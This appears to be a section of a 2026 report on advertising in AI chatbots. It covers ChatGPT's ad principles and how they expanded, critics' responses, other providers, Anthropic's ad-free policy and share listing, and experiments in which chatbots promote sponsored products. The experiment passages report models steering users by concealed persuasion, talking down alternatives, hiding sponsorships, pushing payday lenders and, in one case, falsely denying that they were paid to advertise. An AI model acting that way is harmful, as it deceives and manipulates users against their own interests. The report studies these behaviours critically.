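- **Mission alignment:** advertising supports OpenAI's mission and makes AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence:** ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
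- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalization and clear their ad data, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

The advertising itself has changed a good deal since then.

| | First plan, January 2026 | Added by the end of November 2026 |
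|---|---|---|
| Position | Below the answer | On screen while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Format | A single sponsored product or service | Several advertisers together, product carousels, chats with a sponsor's agent |
| Targeting | The current conversation | Past chats, reactions to earlier ads, custom audiences |
| Sensitive subjects | No ads near topics such as health or politics | Some ads for health and finance |
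| Reach | United States | 89 countries |

OpenAI expanded ad targeting first. Its January plan mentioned only the current conversation, but the tests that began 24 days later also used past chats and past interactions with ads. In February OpenAI promised guardrails against "narrow ads targeting". By August it was offering custom audiences, which in online advertising are usually built from an advertiser's own customer list. A shop could then target its existing customers, a narrower group than everyone who asks about recipes.

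New ad formats followed over the summer. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a July test that put several advertisers in one space, and Modern Retail's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought rows of products to its ads in August. In October, OpenAI announced image ads that appear while a user waits for ChatGPT to generate a picture (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) notes that the image ads take up new space in the app. They also give OpenAI a small reason not to shorten the wait, although nothing suggests that it has slowed image generation.

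In August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes to the rules since March. OpenAI could let a health company advertise and still refuse to place its ad under a conversation about someone's depression. But it had not presented the exclusion of sensitive topics as permanent. In its February announcement, OpenAI described the exclusion as a rule "during our test" and said that the company would expand as its safeguards matured.

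None of this clearly breaks a principle, partly because the principles are so broad. OpenAI could show ads on Plus and still keep its promise of an ad-free paid plan, as long as Pro had none. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out in the first weeks that OpenAI had left this possibility open. Almost any ad that pays for free service fits the first principle. The privacy principle restricts what advertisers learn from OpenAI but doesn't limit how much of a conversation OpenAI itself uses to choose ads.

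The promise about long-term value is under the most pressure. OpenAI may well not optimize for time spent, but the "Code Orange" memo of October 2025 set a target for daily users, which is closely related. Brockman's memo of December 2026 then made expected future revenue the company's main measure. It is hard to see how a company that judges its projects by revenue can put trust first, unless its managers treat lost trust as lost future income. A patient company would do that, but OpenAI may not, because it gives most of its projects a six-month horizon.

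OpenAI has so far kept its most visible promise, to label ads and keep them separate from the answers. Under this report's definition of dark patterns, a labelled ad that users recognise is ordinary marketing, no matter how many countries it runs in.

Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September, will make it harder to separate ads from answers. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Answer independence can't apply there, because the agent exists to represent a business. Whether the format misleads people depends largely on whether they remember, ten messages later, that they are no longer talking to ChatGPT. Controlled experiments in which chatbots promote products inside their replies give some reason for concern.

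### Has anyone tested answer independence?

OpenAI's main evidence that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers is that its ad services, models and code are separate from those that generate replies. This separation appears to prevent the most direct form of influence, in which a bid changes the wording of an answer, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of it. The separation is also meant to let ChatGPT answer on time when the ad system is slow or broken.

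A similar separation at Google did not keep revenue targets from influencing the search team's work. OpenAI could likewise keep advertisers' bids away from the model that writes answers and still let advertising influence which abilities it improves. For example, it could make ChatGPT better at comparing products before making it better at explaining tax forms. That decision might even help users, and it would not violate answer independence as OpenAI defines it.

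*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on 5 August 2026, was the first outside audit of the ads. It used 91 simulated accounts representing different kinds of users. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, lower-income accounts were more likely to see ads, and most of the ads were for consumer goods. The income difference could come from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's matching or what the accounts talked about. Outside the simulation, richer people can also pay for Plus, so the real gap is probably wider.

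Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ads change ChatGPT's answers. Comparing free and paid accounts would not be enough, because the plans can give access to different models. A company could instead use OpenAI's self-service ad system to run its campaign in randomly chosen weeks, while researchers asked ChatGPT the same shopping questions from many accounts every week. If answers are independent of ads, ChatGPT should name the company equally often whether or not the campaign is running. With enough advertisers and questions, this test would detect even the small boost that Brin and Page worried about in 1998. It could miss a bias that entered during training, because that bias would persist after a campaign stopped. Researchers would therefore also need to compare answers from before and after a brand first advertised.

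### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the tests began and explained why in a New York Times essay. *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Workshop Digital, calls the essay "scathing" and quotes its opening, in which Hitzig recalls believing she could help the people building AI.

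Hitzig worried that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they thought it had nothing to sell them. Ads that draw on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She did not argue that advertising is wrong in itself, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. But she doubted that later ones would, because a growing ad business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies. She proposed alternatives, such as having businesses that profit from AI subsidise free access, or giving an independent body real power over how companies use conversations.

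Ten months later, the evidence partly supports her. OpenAI quickly expanded ad targeting from the current conversation to past chats and then to custom audiences, much as she feared. But ads are still labeled and separate from answers, even though annualized ad revenue has risen thirtyfold since the spring, and nobody has caught OpenAI breaking its rule about answers. Her prediction was about what would happen once the company depended on advertising. It doesn't yet, since ads bring in $3 billion a year against projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

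John Battelle, who had reprinted Brin and Page's warning in 2007, also saw a familiar pattern. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), he found the first ads "harmless enough" and compared them with Google's 25 years earlier and Facebook's in 2012. He objected to a sentence in which OpenAI reserved the right to add formats, objectives and ways for businesses to interact with users. That sentence covers most of the changes made since then. Williamson, in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, mentions that two of OpenAI's advertising leaders, Asad Awan and Benji Shomair, used to work at Meta. Their background explains how OpenAI built the business so fast, but it is little evidence of how far they will take it.

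The Center for Humane Technology worries less about broken promises than about what a model might learn if developers reward it for advertising revenue. OpenAI's answering model may never receive such a reward, but according to the October description, a separately trained model nominates ads and the system checks them for likely engagement. If clicks or purchases guide that model's training, it could learn that people who sound lonely late at night buy more, and select ads accordingly, even while the answers remain independent of advertising. OpenAI's filters for sensitive contexts should stop the worst cases if they can recognise loneliness that users don't mention.

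OpenAI's executives reply that users come first. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reports that they tell advertisers this at every meeting, and that for months they confined ads to a small icon and some text. To support this claim, the company reported on 26 March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people rarely dismissed them. At the end of August it said its measures of trust remained strong.

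These claims are weak evidence without the numbers. OpenAI has not explained what its trust metrics measure, how many people they cover or how small a drop they could detect. The March statement came only six weeks into a test in one country. A low dismissal rate may mean that people like the ads, don't notice them or can't be bothered to close them. The withdrawn GPT-4o update also looked good on the measures that OpenAI tracked. Even if trust held up, it would show only that users believe the answers are independent, which they could believe even if it were false.

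The ads don't seem to have driven many people away. ChatGPT's audience kept growing, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that 6% of users will move to a paid plan. If visible, labelled ads drive away so few users, something users can't see would presumably drive away fewer. Forrester also argues that consumers have little reason to trust the principles, since Altman has already changed his mind about advertising once.

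### What other providers do

Google can put ads into AI answers without building a new business. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and draws them from advertisers' existing Search and Shopping campaigns. SE Ranking found that ads appear in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, about as often as in ChatGPT. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that the ads were concentrated in clothing and electronics during the 2026 holiday season. The Gemini app still had no ads in the spring. Google can wait to add them because its search business pays for Gemini, and an ad-free Gemini puts pressure on OpenAI.

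Microsoft places ads in its assistant, Copilot, and keeps them separate from the reply, much as OpenAI does. xAI has been more willing to mix the two. Its owner, Elon Musk, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear among the suggestions made by its chatbot, Grok. That could be a dark pattern, depending on the labelling, since answer independence rules out paid suggestions that look like all the others.

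Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. This applies in most countries, and the only way to opt out is to not use the assistant. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may see ads for boots on Instagram that evening. The chat itself can stay free of ads, so users see no sign of the connection there. OpenAI's ads in ChatGPT are more intrusive, but people can at least see that a conversation led to an ad.

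Anthropic says that Claude will remain ad-free. Perplexity, a search assistant, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 but has since given up advertising, though people can still buy products through its service. This shows that a provider can stop selling ads, but Perplexity lost very little income by doing so. If OpenAI stopped now, it would have to replace $2 billion or $3 billion a year and disappoint 100,000 advertisers shortly before it asks investors to buy its shares.

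## Experiments in which chatbots promote sponsored products

OpenAI keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers, so we can't learn from ChatGPT what would happen if a provider included them. Several research groups have built chatbots that include ads in their answers. Some of their experiments measure how much a sponsor gains when a chatbot promotes its product, which bears on g, the extra profit in the earlier inequality. Others measure how many users notice the promotion, which is q.

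### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. It asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The books cost $7.40 on average, and participants believed they would receive the one they chose. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest, and a participant unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

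Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each search of the catalogue, the chatbot received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored, and displayed its recommendations in a row participants could swipe through. The last column of the table gives the average detection score. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no bias.

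| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed them first on the results page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first in the row, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | Same row, but the model had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
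| Concealed persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position had very little effect. The search result was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the four points the chatbot added were within the margin of error. Persuasive wording added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

The models praised nearly every sponsored book, but they seem to have gained more from making the alternatives less appealing. They attached caveats to other books far more often, and often described them so flatly that there was little reason to read on. Sponsored books got 67 more words on average. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this slant, but the models chose their own tactics and may have used more of them with people who were easily persuaded.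 The models rarely stated plain falsehoods. Much of the bias lay in what they left out about the other books, so a shopper who checked every statement about the sponsored book would usually have found nothing wrong.

### What this means for ads kept apart from answers

These results are a good argument for OpenAI's rule that ads must not influence answers. A sponsor that can buy only a position changes few people's choices. But the rule may also cost a lot of revenue. A chatbot that argued for its sponsors sold their books to more than twice as many people as one that merely listed them first, and sponsors would presumably pay more for that. A provider that falls behind its advertising target could close much of the gap by changing a few lines of the chatbot's instructions.

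The experiment only loosely resembles advertising in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's ads appear in a box below the answer, whereas the chatbot in the experiment put sponsored books among its own recommendations. ChatGPT's ads also reach people who weren't planning to buy anything. The closest match to labelled persuasion is probably a chat with one of OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, and the 55.5% result is a reason to watch those chats closely.

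### When shoppers spend their own money

Participants in the book experiment had little at stake. When the researchers then offered them a dollar in place of the book, about two-thirds took the dollar. People who barely want any of the books are presumably easy to steer from one to another, so a chatbot may have less influence over the choice of a laptop or a mortgage.

Zac and Gal ran a smaller experiment in which participants had more to lose from careless choices. They gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. One reply to a shopper who wanted a black T-shirt included the words "why not invest just a bit more". The steered group spent over a euro more than the group using ordinary search, and their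 purchases had no better ratings on Amazon.

People who used the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini also spent more than the search group, though nobody had paid for a recommendation. Zac and Gal attribute this to the chatbots favouring established brands, while Amazon's search favours best sellers. The high price of a recommended product is therefore poor evidence that someone paid for the recommendation.

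Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. They attribute the advantage to how much information AI can supply quickly, which is consistent with the long descriptions of sponsored books. The donors knew what they were being asked for, so this isn't a dark pattern, but it suggests that chatbots can influence more than choices between cheap books.

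### Do models favour a sponsor when a company asks?

A company that wanted an assistant to push its sponsors would need a model that goes along with it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models for this. They drew up seven conflicts of interest from American advertising rules and from the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. In each, a chatbot could serve the company at the user's expense:

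- recommend a dear sponsored product when an equally good one costs less
- interrupt a purchase from another seller to suggest the sponsor's version
- describe the sponsored product in false or flowery language
- keep quiet about the sponsorship
- hide a flaw in the sponsored product, such as its price
- send the user to a paid service for a task the chatbot could do itself
- recommend a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user

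Most of the tests involved a flight-booking site. The system prompt told the model that the site had deals with certain airlines and suggested, but did not require, that it favour them. A simulated user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. A model could therefore recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying the prompt.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Wu and colleagues also had models help with a maths problem while sponsored by study services, and advise someone in financial trouble while sponsored by payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. In both cases, they told the models to promote the sponsors only when necessary for the user's benefit.

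| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Plugged a study service | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 25% | 0–1% |

Every model solved the maths problem, so none withheld help to make a sale. The order of the models differs between columns. GPT-5.1 never promoted a study service but usually recommended the payday lender, so a reassuring result in one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

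The experiment tests how readily models steer customers when a company asks them to. It doesn't show how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini treat people today, because the researchers wrote the prompt that asked for favouritism. In practice, a travel site that rents a model from OpenAI or Google might well write such a prompt. A promise about ads in ChatGPT would not bind that site, and its customers would depend on the model refusing to follow the prompt.

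That reluctance may disappear when the instruction is firmer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models least likely to act on the hint about flights, but both persuaded people about as well as the other models when Salvi and colleagues told them to. They may also have complied because promoting one decent novel over another is much less harmful than doubling someone's air fare.

When the prompt told models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that wants to protect its customers therefore still has to test whether its instructions do so.

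### Richer users, dearer flights

Wu and colleagues gave the simulated users occupations and circumstances that suggested wealth or hardship. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of the users who seemed wealthy and 49% of the others. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of wealthy users and a much smaller share of poor ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 treated the two groups almost alike.

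*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with exact figures for the user's wealth and the site's commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model seems to have followed the suggestion unless the user plainly couldn't afford the sponsored product, and was not maximising the site's income.

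That is gentler than a salesperson on commission, but two people who ask the same question still get different advice, and neither can see what the other was told. A provider that trained a model on revenue might also remove the restraint, because the training would reward the commission's effect on the advice.

### What the replies left out

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline and asked to book with it. All the models sometimes brought up the sponsor's flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, and most newer models gave the price. But on average, the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude Opus 4.5 did not disclose it at least 95% of the time, although it rarely or never described the sponsored flight as the better one.

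These disclosure rates are less reliable than they look because a language model graded the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 replies, one classified 5% as concealing a sponsorship, and the other two classified about 33% that way. The models agreed much more on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight at all, a question that leaves less room for interpretation.

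Small errors in the method can matter even more. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the flight experiment from its written description, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%. The grading model had been using up its word limit on reasoning before it gave a verdict, so the software recorded every reply as unclear. After the fix, the rate was ten times higher. A reported figure of 40% or 50% for how often a model favours sponsors is therefore best treated as approximate.

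### Newer models

Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, most of them newer than those in the original study, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight 47% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba released in February 2026. The ten models promoted a payday lender in 96% of replies to a user in financial distress, and the two OpenAI models did so in every reply.

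GPT-4o recommended the more expensive flight in 45% of trials, compared with roughly 70% in the study by Wu and colleagues. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies, as Maier and colleagues suggest, or the two groups may have graded replies differently.

Nobody seems to have published the same tests for current flagship models, and the older results don't support a confident guess about how they would behave. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Greater ability alone doesn't make a model treat users better, so the outcome probably depends on what each developer trains for.

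### Passing mentions in unrelated conversations

A chatbot can promote a product when a shopper asks for a recommendation, but a provider might also want to slip a message into conversations about something else. The best evidence on that comes from a political experiment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant with web search and a phone app, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against the views of a random group of them on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally.

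The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the unmodified assistant and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1% of voters, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

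The chatbot had so few chances to bring up basic income that, after five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% still never encountered one. Those who did were barely more persuaded, perhaps because the typical covert mention was 54 words long in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open debate.

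This is compatible with the book experiment. A shopper who asks for a novel has raised the subject, wants advice and can act on it within minutes. The chatbot only has to influence a choice between similar books rather than change a conviction. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that promoting a brand of trainers in the middle of a chat about homework would have little effect each time.

A small effect can still be worth paying for. Velez and colleagues compare the effect they found with that of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate, and campaigns spend heavily on advertisements. But an assistant that mentioned sponsors in every conversation to make up for weak effects would be much easier to catch.

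### What people notice

In the book experiment, 22% of participants reported noticing some bias when the chatbot persuaded them openly, and 15% did when it concealed the attempt. Most of those who noticed could name the books it was promoting. These percentages are better estimates of q than the detection scores, because general suspicion can lead a user to leave even if they don't know which book the chatbot was promoting.

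Even so, these figures overstate how often persuasion made people suspicious. Salvi and colleagues' results imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, and they were not much better than chance at identifying those books. Concealed persuasion therefore made only about five more people in a hundred suspicious. The researchers also asked everyone about bias, whereas a shopper at home would have to think of the question unprompted.

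Ads are also hard to recognize when a chatbot includes them in its help with everyday tasks. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people write stories, meal plans and cover letters with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot mentioned a product in every reply where one could plausibly fit. It added a sentence praising Canva, a design service, to one person's cover letter. At least two-thirds of those who got ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some mistook links to sponsors for references and trusted the chatbot more because of them.

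People who got unlabelled ads from GPT-4o rated its replies as more helpful and credible than people who got no ads. The difference may be due to chance, since each group had only around 30 people, but it suggests that the ads did no obvious damage. GPT-3.5 was clumsier, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson", according to a presentation of the published version of *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues. If better models hide ads better, q will fall as models improve, but a comparison of two old models is weak evidence of a trend.

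Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, advise the public to look for faint labels, sudden shifts in tone and little-known brands. The last tip should help against small advertisers but won't help against those with the largest budgets, because chatbots recommend famous brands anyway.

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose assistant covertly argued about basic income rated it as slightly more biased than other participants rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, though both differences were under 0.15 points on a five-point scale. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but this is weak evidence of whether they would have left, because they were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.

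### Would concealed promotion pay?

These figures allow a rough check of the inequality. Suppose a free user buys one $7.40 book a month through an assistant, and sponsors pay a hypothetical 10% commission. Concealed persuasion raised sponsored choices by 14 percentage points over neutral placement, so it would earn about 10 cents more per user per month. Suppose also that the persuasion makes an extra 5% of users suspicious in a month and that half of them leave.

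ChatGPT's advertising income is about $2.50 per user per year. If all of that were profit, losing 2.5% of users would cost six cents a year per current user, and the design would still be profitable. At the earlier margin of $5 a month, the same loss among subscribers would cost $1.50 a year per subscriber, and the design would lose money. On these numbers, a provider has reason to protect its subscribers from hidden promotion and much less reason to protect people on the free plan.

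The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. Half is probably too high for s, since the covert political campaign changed people's willingness to continue so little. But the 5% figure comes from one shopping session, and someone who shops with the same assistant every week has more chances to notice.

The profit from hidden promotion also depends on how sponsors pay. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the chatbot mentioned products about eight times per conversation, but only seven of the 179 participants clicked any link. A provider that charged by the click would have earned almost nothing from ads that many people found helpful. To profit, it would need to charge for mentions or take a share of sales.

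### Do labels help?

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising, and the law often requires them. Tang and colleagues tested a small blue "Sponsored" link, modelled on Google's, at the bottom right of each reply. About half the people shown the link never noticed it, and only a handful clicked it to find out more. Many more brought up the advertising with the chatbot, for instance by telling it to remove the part about Nike. When one participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, the chatbot said it was not.

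A more visible label did little to change choices. Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and marked each of those books, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored one. Their experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about ten points, and they recruited the labelled group a couple of weeks after the unlabelled one. The label may therefore have prevented some sponsored choices, but it clearly left most of the effect in place.

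This is probably because a label shows shoppers that somebody paid for one book to be included, but not that the model described the other four less enthusiastically for the same reason. The models slanted their descriptions just as much when labels were displayed, and some even presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

The labelled group's detection score of 35% looks very low for people who could see the labels. But some of them may not have regarded an openly labelled promotion as bias, so the score may underestimate how much they understood.

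After the task, the researchers told participants which books the chatbot had promoted and let them reconsider taking the dollar instead of their book. This comes close to a direct test of whether the persuasion was a dark pattern, because it shows what people chose once they knew about the promotion. In each of the three persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was as large among people who had seen the labels, so the labels had evidently left out something that mattered. Most people stood by their choice. But they couldn't switch to a different book, so the test can't show how many would have preferred one that the chatbot had talked down.

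In Tang and colleagues' study, labels reduced trust in the chatbot, and in the book experiment they did little to protect buyers. This gives providers a reason to make clear labels fainter, as Google did.

### Asking for a comparison

Users who suspect that a chatbot favors sponsors can protect themselves more effectively than labels do. In the flight test, Maier and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, asking for a neutral table of every flight and then for the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. An instruction from the company to serve only the customer had reduced GPT-4o's rate much less, from 45% to 26%.

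The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the sentence also included a rule for choosing. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked almost as well, with open-weight models recommending sponsored flights 2% of the time. A rule like that is much harder to state for a novel or a therapist, where price isn't the main consideration. The method also depends on the model having access to the relevant alternatives. If a company withheld cheaper flights from the model, the table would look neutral but still mislead the user.

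Maier and colleagues don't expect people who urgently need money to shop around, and they conclude that only safety training by the developer can protect these users. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always refused to recommend payday lenders under a prompt that almost every other model followed, which shows that a developer can produce a model that resists such instructions.

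## Claude without advertising, and Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic, whose Claude model refused to recommend payday lenders in those tests, has also promised to keep advertising out of its assistant. It is the clearest exception among the large providers to the prediction that all of them will eventually manipulate users for money. Its shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, and whether it remains an exception depends on what the promise costs the company and how its managers respond to outside shareholders.

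### What Anthropic promised

In *Claude is a space to think*, a statement from February 2026, Anthropic promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's replies, and that Claude would not mention sponsors' products unless users asked for them. This goes further than OpenAI's principle of answer independence, which covers the replies but permits labelled ads below them.

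The statement gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can look into the likely causes, such as stress or bad habits. For an assistant whose provider sells ads, the conversation is also an opportunity to sell something. Anthropic accepts that helping the user and making a sale often coincide, but argues that users shouldn't have to wonder which aim shaped the advice.

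Anthropic objects even to ads that stay separate from the replies, because they reward a company for how long people spend with an assistant and how often they return, while the most useful conversation may be a short one. This argument is sound, but it partly applies to Anthropic too. According to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's share prospectus, Anthropic offers free access largely to build awareness and habits, hoping people will later pay. It therefore has a reason to want free users to return, though not to prolong their conversations.

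Anthropic also argues from history that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets and product plans. Google's sales quotas and OpenAI's widening ad targeting are examples. A complete ban is also easier to check than a promise of independence, since a single sponsored link would visibly break it. But paid mentions inside replies would be as hard to detect in Claude as in any other chatbot.

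The promise has two gaps. First, Anthropic says that if it needs to revisit the policy, it will be open about its reasons. That openness would give users a chance to leave, but it would not prevent a reversal, and Altman's position that ads were a "last resort" lasted only two years. Second, Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish if the user starts the process, but it does not say whether it would accept a commission. If a user asked Claude to book a hotel and some hotels paid Anthropic more than others, the company would have a motive to favour them even though no advertiser had started the conversation.

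### Who pays for Claude

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the first half of that year, only about a fifth of its revenue came from subscriptions rather than businesses' usage fees. That fifth included plans for teams and large companies, so individual subscribers account for less than 20%, perhaps much less.

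With customers like these, Anthropic gives up little revenue by refusing ads. If 100 million people used Claude for free (an invented figure), ads would bring in $250 million at ChatGPT's advertising income of about $2.50 per user per year. That is under 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Even at the $37 per person estimated earlier for Google, ads would add only about 5%. To earn that money, Anthropic would risk annoying businesses that trust Claude with their code and confidential documents. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, called Claude "just not competitive" as a consumer platform in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. A company with a small consumer audience has less advertising space to sell.

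Anthropic's refusal to run ads could therefore come from strong principles or simply from a calculation that ads would bring in little money. Only a refusal when ads would bring in a lot of money could distinguish the two.

Individual users can be worth more to Anthropic than their subscriptions, though. 极客公园 describes how software developers try Claude themselves, then persuade their employers to buy it. In the earlier inequality, V is the profit a provider loses when a user leaves. For a developer, V includes some chance of losing a large business contract, which makes manipulation less attractive. Anthropic has less to lose if a retired teacher on the free plan leaves, because no such contract is at risk.

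### The people who can't pay

OpenAI objects that an ad-free service leaves out people who can't afford a subscription. At Davos, Friar defended advertising on the grounds that the mission covers more than "humanity who can pay", an argument that applies directly to Anthropic. In its February statement, Anthropic acknowledged that its choice had drawbacks and pointed to other ways of widening access, including training for educators in more than 60 countries, discounts for nonprofits and better small models for free users. It also said it might offer cheaper plans and regional prices. None of these measures widens access nearly as much as a free service used by more than a billion people.

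Anthropic counts the computing that free users consume as a sales and marketing expense. That category came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, though it also covers staff, advertising campaigns and fees to partners. A business has reason to expand its marketing budget only while the spending brings in customers. A free user who will never subscribe, and has no employer to persuade to buy Claude, only costs Anthropic money, though an advertiser might pay to reach that person.

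But advertisers usually pay less to reach people with little to spend, so ads probably help users on middling incomes more than the poorest. The objection is still a good reason not to want every provider to copy Anthropic. It supports labelled ads like ChatGPT's, but it doesn't justify hidden sponsorship, which OpenAI has ruled out.

### What changes when a company lists its shares

On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 per share. Demand was so strong that the company charged $83 the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Investors bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), including the underwriters' extra allotment, for about $93.5 billion.

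The share price has swung widely since then. The first trade was at $111.50, according to *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026), a German market report. The price fell to $73.85 the following week before closing at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December it was about $121, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). Two weeks of trading is far too short a period to show whether investors will press for different products, but it does show how much a company's market value can change before the company changes anything users would notice.

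A listed company reports its results every quarter, and analysts compare them with forecasts. Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third. Growth of 47% in three months would be excellent for almost any other company, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, working from a slightly lower estimate, called it "not good growth" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). When expectations are that high, managers can miss them even when the business is doing very well, as Google's advertising executives did in 2019.

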